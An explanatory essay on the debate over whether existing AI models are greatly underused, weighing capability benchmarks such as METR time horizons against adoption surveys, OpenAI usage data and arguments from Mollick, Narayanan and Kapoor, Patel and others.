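# Are current AI capabilities greatly underused? The debate over a deployment overhang

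## What the overhang claim says and how the gap is measured

A deployment overhang is useful work that existing AI models could do but that people and firms do not yet give them. AI companies, economists and commentators disagree about its size. A large overhang would mean that the economy could change a great deal without further advances in AI, while a small one would mean that AI's economic effect has stayed limited mostly because of what the models cannot do.

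Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies how people use AI at work, thinks the overhang is large. At the end of 2025 he told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that even if AI development stopped that day, ten years of disruption would follow while people worked out what to do with it. Six months earlier, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) had argued in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay about artificial general intelligence, that if AI progress stopped then, the existing systems would not transform the economy more than the internet did. He argued that large companies hold back because it is hard to get normal humanlike labour out of the models, not because their management is stodgy, and he attributed this difficulty mainly to the models' inability to learn on the job.

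Patel's and Mollick's positions are closer than they sound. Patel guessed that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. That is an upper bound, but losing even half that share would make for a disruptive decade. Mollick gave no estimate of how much work the models could take over. The two also imagined progress stopping at different dates, six months apart, and models improved in between. Testing either claim requires specifying the date of the models and the quantity to measure.

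### Freezing the models, freezing the organisations

Two thought experiments make the dispute more precise. In the first, the models stay as they are in December 2026 while firms, schools and governments spend ten years adapting to them by connecting them to files and software, retraining staff and rewriting procedures. The deployment overhang is the extra useful work that results. In the second, organisations keep their present procedures and habits, and only the models improve. The extra work in that case is the work now lost because models lack capability.

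Capability here means what a model can do reliably when it has reasonable tools, information and instructions. If an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software tools) cannot reconcile a firm's accounts because nobody gave it a login, the lost work counts as overhang. If it has the login but still makes errors that a bookkeeper would have stopped making after a month of corrections, the lost work is due to limited capability.

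Both experiments can yield large gains, but those gains need not add up to the gain from making both changes together. Purely for illustration, let the value of the work that models do in organisations be V = m × o, where m represents the models and o the organisations. Both m and o are 1 today and could rise to 3. Adapting the organisations alone raises V from 1 to 3, a gain of 2, and so does improving the models alone. Doing both raises V to 9, a gain of 8, so half of the total gain appears only when both change. Either side of the debate can credit that half to the factor it favours and say that this factor accounts for 75% of the possible gain.

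The shares can also overlap because one remedy can replace the other. For example, a model might misfile invoices because the firm never wrote down its approval rules. The firm could write them down, or a better model could infer them from last year's invoices. Either remedy would recover all the lost work, so the whole loss can be attributed to the firm or to the model.

Some claims about what would happen if AI progress stalled fall outside the definition of an overhang, which covers only existing models. Patel quotes Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that even if progress stalled, white-collar tasks should be automated within five years because it is easy enough to collect data on them. That forecast may be right, but it relies on training models further, job by job, so it concerns models that do not exist yet.

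### What the models can do

The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and run the models on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, found that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The update estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

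The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their absolute length. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measurements are weakest for long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained in March that METR's suite then had few long tasks and that their human times were often guesses. One leading model's horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks.

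The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI also varies along the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters for any argument that the overhang grew sharply because horizons grew tenfold and usage did not, since a tenfold increase in horizon does not mean ten times as much useful work.

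A more serious difficulty for the overhang claim is that most of the tasks have answers a program can check, while an employer's work often does not. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do report improvement on hard-to-score tasks too. But a model with a 27-hour horizon on checkable software problems does not necessarily have one in a marketing department, and a firm that doesn't use it there for work of that length is not leaving that capability unused. A success rate of one in two is also too low for most delegation.

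Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this point with figures that OpenAI and Google released on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If people who build the models, and have every reason to use them well, can only get them to do short tasks, then much of the gap between benchmark results and ordinary office work is probably due to missing capability. The comparison isn't conclusive, because research inside an AI company also involves messy files and undocumented rules, but it is a good reason not to infer the size of the overhang directly from benchmark scores.

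### How much people use them

Researchers measure AI use by surveying firms or workers, or by looking at records of payments and of what people type into chatbots. Estimates for the United States range from 12% to 78%.

The US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks, has the longest regular series on firms' use of AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of firms using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The share had reached 25.0% by the two weeks ending on 1 November, up from 17.3% a year before, according to the table of Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

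Question wording explains part of the wide range. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes two changes to the Bureau's wording. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services"; since then it has asked about any business function. A law firm that used a chatbot only for its job adverts could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* reports that the broader question doubled the measured rate. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", adding the old name in brackets. This seems to have made little difference, as the rate was 24.6% just before the change and 24.2% just after.

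How firms are weighted matters as much. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), and a simple count of firms gives a two-person plumbing business the same weight as a bank. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports an adoption rate of 18% for the winter of 2025–26, which rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

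Other studies survey different groups or use payment data. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed workers in the US and six European countries. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment data and finds that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, gives a payments figure for the same month from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers probably use more AI than most firms. He presents it alongside a survey in 97 countries by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 36% of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

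| What counts as use | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workers who used generative AI for work every day in the past week | Nov 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| US firms using AI in any business function | to 1 Nov 2026 | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
| The same question, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | Jan – Feb 2026 | 43% | Bick and colleagues |
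| US firms in Ramp's records that paid for AI that month | Sep 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Firms in four countries whose executives report active use | early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Share of the US labour force at firms that have adopted AI | Nov 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| McKinsey respondents whose organisation uses AI regularly | May – June 2026 | nearly 90% | Benaich |

The difference between any use and deep use matters most for the overhang claim. In the worker survey that Allen draws on, 41% of the labour force used generative AI at work in November 2025, more than three times the share that used it daily. More than two thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Bick and colleagues asked workers how much time AI had saved them, and the reported savings equalled 2.3% of working time across all US workers,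 counting non-users as zero. So a large minority of workers use AI, but only for a small part of their jobs. The same pattern would appear whether people were ignoring most of what the models can do or the models could do only a small part of most jobs, so adoption surveys alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### OpenAI's evidence for an overhang

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them, and tries to measure it from the company's own usage logs. Company executives made the same case publicly that winter. Fidji Simo wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that models can do far more than most people experience day to day. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive,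 had argued along similar lines, and described their shared message as saying that users are the bottleneck.

OpenAI's main statistic is based on reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. The company treats the number of tokens as a sign of how hard a request was. Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, a user at the 95th percentile used 7 times as many as the median user. Per message the ratio was almost 3, so a good part of the gap comes from heavier users sending more messages. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus user. Among active users of the company's Enterprise product, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

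These numbers show that people use ChatGPT very unequally, but they do not measure how much capability goes unused, because they compare users with other users rather than with what the model could do. If every subscriber already got everything useful out of the model, the ratio might still be 7, since a programmer would consume far more reasoning than someone who plans meals and writes the occasional letter. The ratio could also be close to 1 while the overhang was enormous, if nobody had discovered any use beyond spell-checking.

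The 19% figure has the same weakness, since a recruiter or a receptionist on a company-wide licence may have no data to analyse. OpenAI adds that, in a survey of 9,000 workers, those who used more of the advanced features said they saved more time. But people whose work suits the tools would both use them more and save more time. To show an overhang, a study would have to test whether deeper use helps light users when their work stays the same.

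OpenAI concedes part of this in a footnote, which calls the comparison an "imperfect proxy" because it does not measure the ceiling of what the tools can do, as tests such as GDPval, the company's benchmark of professional tasks, do. The company still maintains that its figures understate the overhang, since they leave out its most advanced users. Including those users would raise the ratio, but the comparison would still not measure that ceiling. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, who runs the company's programme for governments, describes the overhang as a gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. OpenAI defines the overhang differently, but its data fit Osborne's description.

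OpenAI also sells the product that it says people underuse, and the report goes on to promote that government programme. This is a reason to want evidence from elsewhere, though it does not make the claim false. Even Simo's plan for closing the gap calls for better models as well as better use, with improvements in coding, producing documents and organisational memory.

### Comparing use with the work AI could do

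A better test compares actual use with an estimate of the work that AI could take over. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) attempts this on a large scale. Two Claude models, made by Anthropic, rated 18,796 descriptions of work tasks by how much of each one an AI agent of October 2026 could carry out, given the goal and access to the necessary systems. The paper then weights the ratings by employment in 146 countries. By this estimate, tasks in which an agent could take over at least substantial steps make up 35.2% of the world's working time. Tasks it could complete in full, with a person only assigning the work and accepting the result, make up 2.5%.

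To measure use, they took Anthropic's published data on who uses Claude and for what. They had predicted that middle-income countries would use AI less than their mix of jobs allows, but found no such shortfall. Across 101 countries, delegable work and Claude use per working-age adult correlate at r = 0.86. They conclude that usage follows delegable work instead of lagging behind it, which seems to be a direct reply to OpenAI's statements about countries falling behind.

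This reply is weaker than it looks, because a correlation compares the order and spacing of countries and isn't affected by the overall level of use. If every country used AI for a tenth of the work it could delegate, r could still be 0.86, or even 1. Income may also drive both delegable work and usage. In the same data, national income per head accounts for 71% of the variation in delegable work, and richer countries have more people who can pay for a subscription. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also caution that the usage figures cover one company's product and count conversations, not delegated work, and that models from the same company produced the ratings, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared view of which work suits Claude.

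The fit is looser between occupations. Delegable work correlates with observed Claude use at r = 0.69, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Some occupations evidently use Claude much less than the ratings would predict, and others use it more. The correlation cannot show whether the low users are missing an opportunity or the raters misjudged their work.

Comparing levels appears to favour Mollick. The same ratings put the delegable share of US working time at 51.9%, while American workers reported time savings of 2.3%. The 51.9% is uncertain, however, because it includes tasks in which a person must still do an essential step or check the output, ignores cost and law, and depends on how the researchers prompt the rating model. When they told the main rating model that it was a coding agent with tools, the share of a test sample that it rated at least partly delegable rose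 from 37.6% to 56.8%. The savings figure also dates from the start of 2026, before the agents that the ratings assume. The gap is consistent with a large overhang, but equally with a great deal of work in which checking the agent would use up most of the time it saved.

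## What slows the use of models that are already capable

If existing models could take over much more work, firms that don't use them for it are giving up profit. Anyone who thinks the overhang is large has to explain why firms would do that for years. The usual explanation is that most organisations are slow to give a model access, find out what it does well and change the work around it, and that even a capable model produces little until they do.

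### Mollick's case

In *The IT department*, an essay in The Economist, Mollick (2026) wrote that companies treat AI like any other business software, fitting it into existing processes, setting performance targets for it and handing it to the IT department. According to the news site Hvylya, he considers this a mistake because IT departments exist to minimise risk, while finding good uses for AI takes experiments, many of which fail. In a later podcast interview, Sana's *Ethan Mollick*, he added that legal departments also have an incentive to minimise risk.

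A cautious department can prevent a firm from using a capable model on work that involves sensitive material, such as customer files. Mollick wrote in *Making AI Work*, a May 2025 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that the general counsel's office is often the choke point, because many firms still banned AI over privacy worries that he considered outdated. Other firms allow AI but use it only for minor tasks, such as searching company documents. UNLEASH's *If you're not delegating work to AI, you’re not experimenting hard enough* (2026) quotes Mollick as saying that people can now assign an AI seven or eight hours of work. Firms that limit AI to document search use almost none of that capability.

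Targets also waste capability. If managers require 90% of employees to use AI every week, employees will comply, often by producing reports and slides that nobody needs, which Mollick calls "workslop". A target of a 10% improvement pushes people to speed up what they already do, because nobody can promise a 10% gain from something untried.

Workers who find good uses for AI often hide them. According to the newsletter post, use of companies' official chatbots tends to level off at about 20% of staff, while over 40% of American workers said they used AI at work. The two percentages come from different groups, so the difference between them only roughly indicates how much use is hidden. Mollick calls the hidden users "secret cyborgs" and thinks they are mostly being sensible. They may fear punishment, lose credit for their work, or expect the firm to respond with layoffs or a heavier workload.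 When an insurance clerk secretly drafts letters with a chatbot, the model is already doing that work, so it isn't part of the overhang, but 200 other clerks never learn the method.

Even when people use AI openly and skilfully, it may change little if the rest of the process stays the same. Suppose that coding takes up 30% of the time between the idea for a software feature and its release, and that AI makes the coding ten times faster. Coding then takes 3% of the original time, so the whole process is only 27% shorter. The other 70% is spent on meetings, reviews and approvals, which a better coding model does not speed up.

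Mollick's remedy has three parts: leadership, crowd and lab. Leaders describe what future work should look like, permit experiments and reward people who reveal what they have found, ideally with an assurance that no one will lose their job as a result. The crowd is the workforce, whose experienced members can quickly tell where AI helps in their own jobs. The lab is a small group that turns their discoveries into tools for everyone and tests each new model on the firm's own tasks. It also builds automated processes that don't work yet, so that it can retry them when a better model arrives. Mollick thereby concedes that current models still can't do some of the useful work.

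The evidence for the remedy is thin. Mollick draws on conversations with many companies, and his public examples are mostly of what firms are attempting. He told Sana that some have replaced ten-year plans for updating old software with six-month ones, but he gave no results. In a partial rebuttal, Microsoft agrees that the gap between what models can do and what firms deploy is enormous, but argues that controls on identity, permissions and data allow firms to use AI widely. Microsoft sells such controls, but a firm would be reckless to let an agent change customer records without them, so some of what Mollick counts as obstruction is necessary preparation.

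### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Mollick writes as if a determined chief executive could remove most of these obstacles. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think many of them are beyond any one firm's control. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that its transformative effects will take decades.

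Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises a scheme that divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion covers the changes in processes, organisational structures, laws and norms that support its use. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models mainly speed up the early ones.

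Factory electrification is the standard precedent. Owners first replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. They made big gains only decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the flow of work. Some systems are never overhauled in this way. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the harm the delay does.

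The guide also contains one of the better pieces of evidence for an overhang. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Users had to pick these models from a menu. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 with a switch that chose the model for them, use rose dramatically. GPT-5 was also a new model, and more use doesn't prove more benefit, but users had clearly left an available capability almost unused for months because of how the product presented it. Mollick similarly told Sana that AI companies build good tools for coders because they understand coding, while managers, who are 14 times as numerous, have nothing comparable.

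Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the models can do as much as their test scores suggest, so all this supports Mollick less than it seems to. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that GPT-4's reported top-10% score on the bar exam reveals very little about its ability to practise law. The exam tests subject knowledge, where language models are strongest, and leaves out practical skills that are hard to examine. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper which, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. If an agent fails unpredictably one time in ten, someone still has to check all ten results. Since capability means what a model can do reliably, the overhang is smaller than accuracy scores imply.

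Narayanan and Kapoor have recently restated both parts of their argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics and that their framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will. They also described a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own test of open-ended work, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents had written.

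In a note this year, Narayanan explained why he expects no sudden jump even if AI can do every task in most office jobs. He predicts that AI will do whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people will do the work in between, which is essential but hard to define. If he is right, the time people need for that work will limit output. It would also be hard to say whether the limit came from a missing ability or from how organisations divide up work.

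The estimate of decades is the weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. It is based on earlier technologies, which needed new wiring, machines or buildings, whereas a firm can get a new model the day it comes out. They reply that getting access is only one step and was never the slowest. That seems right for hospitals and courts, but it is less convincing for a ten-person design studio, which has few procedures to rewrite and nobody to ask for permission.

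### Why productivity may fall first

Reorganising around a new technology costs money before it brings any in, which can make a useful technology look useless. Measured productivity dips while firms reorganise and then rises, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers make 100 units a day. With AI, 95 workers could make the same number. The firm keeps all 100 but assigns 10 of them to redesign its processes, so the remaining 90 make 90 × 100/95 = 94.7 units. The redesign may be valuable, but it doesn't appear as output in the accounts. The firm's measured productivity therefore falls by 5.3%, even though each worker still making units makes 5.3% more than before.

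Now suppose the redesign works and all 100 workers together can make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by 27%, from 94.7 to 120. That overstates the improvement, because part of the rise is a return on the ten redesigners' earlier work, which nobody counted. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied this reasoning to computers and estimated that counting such hidden investment in hardware and software would put US productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official level.

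Learning to work with AI takes time from other work at first. Microsoft's article says some of the company's product teams spent three weeks on a programme that put learning to work differently with AI ahead of the features they were supposed to deliver. Three weeks is about 6% of a year, and few firms will willingly give up that much time.

The J-curve explains how a large overhang could coexist with disappointing figures, but those figures are not evidence for the J-curve. If the AI in the example were worthless, the 90 workers would make 90 units, and output would drop by 10%. An outsider sees a fall in both cases and rarely knows how many people are busy with redesign. The outsider can distinguish the two cases only by whether output later rises, and a firm that believes in the J-curve can wait a long time for that rise.

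If organisation is the obstacle, well-run firms should adopt AI sooner, and there is some evidence that they do. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, firms with higher scores for management practices were more likely to use AI. This finding fits Mollick's general view better than his advice, because firms score higher if they track performance indicators, which he told Sana are "the biggest enemy" at this stage. But he was talking about what firms do with AI once they have it, which an adoption rate doesn't measure. Well-managed firms also tend to be larger and employ more office workers, so part of the link may reflect the kind of work they do.

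### Law, liability and computing power

Some limits would remain even if every manager followed Mollick's advice. In medicine, doctors answer for their decisions under malpractice law and professional codes, and regulators must approve medical devices. A doctor must therefore still review the conclusions of a model that diagnoses well, so the model saves only the difference in time between reviewing a case and working it out. In the guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors said they used AI. Much of this use was for tasks like transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

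Legal limits vary in how much useful work they block. Clinical trials take years because new drugs can be dangerous, and a model that proposes better molecules doesn't remove that danger. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues say that bans on AI-enabled legal advice protect the status quo at the expense of progress. If a ban stops a competent model from doing work, that work is part of the overhang. If a rule exists because nobody has yet shown that the model is safe, it is unclear whether the model has the capability at all.

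Limited computing power also slows adoption by making heavy use expensive. Mollick described to Sana a small security company, StrongDM, where no human may write or look at the code. AI agents write it, other agents try to break it, and people only decide whether to ship the result. The company has sold products made this way. Its rules call for spending $1,000 per person per day on AI usage, or $250,000 over a year of 250 working days. If a million workers used AI as heavily, it would cost $250 billion a year, and suppliers would need enough chips to serve them all at once. Most jobs would need far less, and prices for a given level of capability have tended to fall. But a firm that knows exactly what a model could do for it may still be right not to pay for the heaviest uses.

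### If AI were that capable, wouldn't firms just hire it?

Patel thinks explanations of this kind are mostly wrong. In his December 2025 essay *Thoughts on AI progress*, he called diffusion lag "cope", an excuse for overlooking what the models cannot do. He argued that firms hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and a bad hire is expensive. A human-level AI would be much easier to hire, because it could read a company's messages and files within minutes and its copies could share what any of them had learned. A firm that liked one copy could start a hundred more without interviewing anybody. Employers would therefore rush to buy such workers. They already pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies earn only a tiny fraction of that. Patel concluded that the models must lack abilities that employees have.

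Mollick's interview with Sana suggests an answer, although he wasn't responding to Patel. He said that much of what people need to know at work is never written down. In some organisations, for example, getting the hardest assignment is a reward, and in others it is a punishment. This doesn't fully defend the adoption explanation, because firms expect new employees to pick up the same unwritten rules, and a model that can't do so lacks an ability. Mollick thinks that agents can infer a good deal when they have a project's full history and not just instructions, which would make the problem partly one of access. Microsoft's article is closer to Patel on this point. It compares today's AI to a new hire who is on day one at every task, and advises firms to write their procedures down for it. Microsoft sells AI to businesses, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness.

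Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel on Patel's podcast in February 2026 that diffusion is a real constraint and doesn't come only from the models' limits. He said adoption is faster than for any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast. A large company has to get a new tool through legal, security and compliance reviews and persuade executives to pay for it, while a start-up can begin the same day. He added that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Both points are plausible, but they support a delay of months or a few years, not the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. It is also unclear how much of the revenue growth came from wider adoption and how much from better capabilities, since customers were buying better models each year.

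Patel's argument works well against the idea that today's models are equivalent to employees whom firms are too stodgy to hire, but it doesn't show that the overhang is small. Hiring is easy for firms because a person fits into a job that already exists. Suppose that three clerks each spend a third of their time on tasks that a current model does reliably. The model could do the equivalent of one full-time job, but there is no such job for it to fill. To gain anything, the firm has to regroup the rest of the clerks' work into two jobs, decide who checks the model's output, and find something for the third clerk to do. This is the slow reorganisation that Mollick, Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It is necessary because the model lacks some of a clerk's abilities, as Patel says, but the current model could still take over a third of the clerks' work.

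The hiring analogy is much stronger for future AI that could do the whole job, because a firm could put such a system in an existing post without changing its procedures. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also rejects their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. But such a system still could not sign a prescription where the law requires a doctor, and the supply of chips would limit how many copies could run.

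## Which abilities current models may lack

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect most office jobs to remain only partly automated for a long time, because they think almost every job requires some ability that current models lack. A clerk might hand a third of her work to a model, for example, but she would still have to do the rest. Neither is hostile to automation, and Fortune reported in 2025 that both were leaving Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work throughout the economy.

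### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Erdil and Besiroglu explained their view to Patel in an April 2025 podcast interview, *AGI is still 30 years away*. (Patel has invested in Mechanize.) Erdil said that travel agents spend only a small part of their time booking flights and hotels, though people tend to think that is their job, so software that did it perfectly would leave most of their work untouched. Patel objected that everything else people do on a computer consists of steps like booking a flight. Erdil answered that everything people do in the world consists of moving parts of their bodies, and that the hard part is putting the movements together.

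He also doubted that models could act on what they knew. At the time, Claude was playing the video game Pokémon Red and got stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon, even though it could probably have given a stuck player decent advice about the cave.

Besiroglu suggested that models might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently, and combine text with images and other kinds of input. He based his estimate of how long this would take on the past decade, when a major new ability, such as playing complex games or using language, had arrived about every three years. Each had come with a roughly thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training. He thought that computing power could grow another 1,000 to 10,000 times before data centres and power plants took up a sizeable share of world output. At the earlier rate, that would be enough for only one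 of the three abilities he had named. Erdil guessed that AI able to do literally everything a remote worker does would arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu put it about five years earlier.

The count is uncertain because there is no clear standard for what counts as one major ability. Someone who considers coherence and independence the same ability, or thinks one training method could produce both, would estimate a much earlier date.

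### Why ten-minute tasks stay with people

A lack of long-term coherence can't explain why people still write their own emails. In *Where is my ten-minute AGI?* (2025), Epoch AI asked why so many short tasks remained unautomated when METR had found that the best models could do hour-long ones. Part of the answer is that time horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. If METR had tested chess instead of software, the same method might have given computers of the early 1990s a time horizon of hours or days.

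Reliability matters too. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the one-hour horizon to about 15 minutes. Epoch AI's extrapolation to 99% gave less than a minute, though the fitted curve is a poor guide at such extremes.

The effect is worse when a job has many steps. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and each succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others. The whole task then succeeds 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds about 90% of the time, so an improvement that looks small on a test of single steps cuts the failure rate from 40% to 10%. If a reviewer catches and repairs half of the errors in the 95% case, each step in effect succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole task about 78%. Real errors aren't independent, but this example shows how a model can be good at every step of a task and still be a poor choice for doing it alone.

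Other emails stay with people because the model lacks the information or expertise to answer them. Replying to a job offer requires knowing whether the recipient wants the job and when she is free to talk. Following up on a conversation requires knowing what was said. If the model lacks only access to a calendar, a firm can provide it today, so the work left to people is overhang. Recording everybody's conversations would require new infrastructure and raise privacy problems. And if a colleague wants comments on specialised work that is beyond the model's abilities, more access won't help.

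Epoch AI also cites a 2025 survey in which 27% of respondents had never deliberately used AI at work. Of those non-users, 58% said AI tools were not helpful, required or used for their work, while only 14% said they did not understand how to use them. This favours the capability explanation, but people who don't use AI are not well placed to judge what it can do. In a forecasting challenge that Epoch AI also mentions, the median participant seems to have predicted GPT-4's successes and failures less well than someone who answered "50%" every time.

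Mollick now concedes much of this. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's newest model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He noted that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. When he told the model to launch a business that would take him no more than 20 minutes a month, it screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick stopped the experiment before the launch and doubts that the model could have run the business alone. But he suspects he could have made a real attempt at it with a few hours of human work a week.

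If he is right, the missing abilities take up few hours of work but are indispensable. AI could then do most of the work of a business but not run one, so people's assessments of AI would depend on which of the two they asked about.

### Learning on the job

Patel thinks the main missing ability is continual learning, which means getting better at a job through experience and feedback and keeping the improvement. In his June 2025 essay on AGI, he wrote that he had spent over 100 hours trying to build small language-model tools for producing his podcast. He had models clean up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post, and write essays with him passage by passage. These short, text-in, text-out tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten.

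A newly hired editor might do no better than the model in the first week. But the editor would see which clips did well, hear what Patel disliked, and be far better after six months, whereas the model would start each session from the same point. Patel could keep rewriting the model's instructions, but he compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next one, who has to play well from the notes alone.

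In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei replied that models may not need to learn on the job as people do, because training on a broad range of material already gives them much of what a person would pick up from experience. Models can also take in much more while in use. A context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, can hold a million tokens, which would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei thought broad training and long context might be enough to produce most of the economic value, and that AI companies might solve continual learning anyway within a year or two.

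One of Patel's own observations supports Amodei. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs but became useful once it had seen how he rewrote them. This understanding disappeared when the session ended, but if a few corrected paragraphs are enough, a user can save them and load them next time. Patel doubted that written summaries could preserve such tacit knowledge outside software engineering, where the code records most of what a newcomer has to learn.

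### Separate tasks and whole projects

Benchmarks of office work give very different impressions depending on whether they test parts of jobs or whole ones. OpenAI's GDPval consists of separate, well-specified tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that complex benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will do people's jobs. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object instead that GDPval picks its fields by their share of the economy when AI's impact is concentrated in a few. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to track the best models, but broad coverage is an advantage for estimating an overhang. GDPval's drawback for this purpose is that someone has already turned a messy job into a clear task.

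The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 paid projects from 358 freelancers, with a median length of 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the centre's results, the success rate was 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects, but its score would have been 14.6% even if it had failed all the others.

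A deliverable with one serious flaw counts as a failure even if it would save a freelancer hours, so a model that scores 16% may still be useful on the other 84% of projects. The projects also lean towards 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would do in a payroll office. Several stronger models have come out since July.

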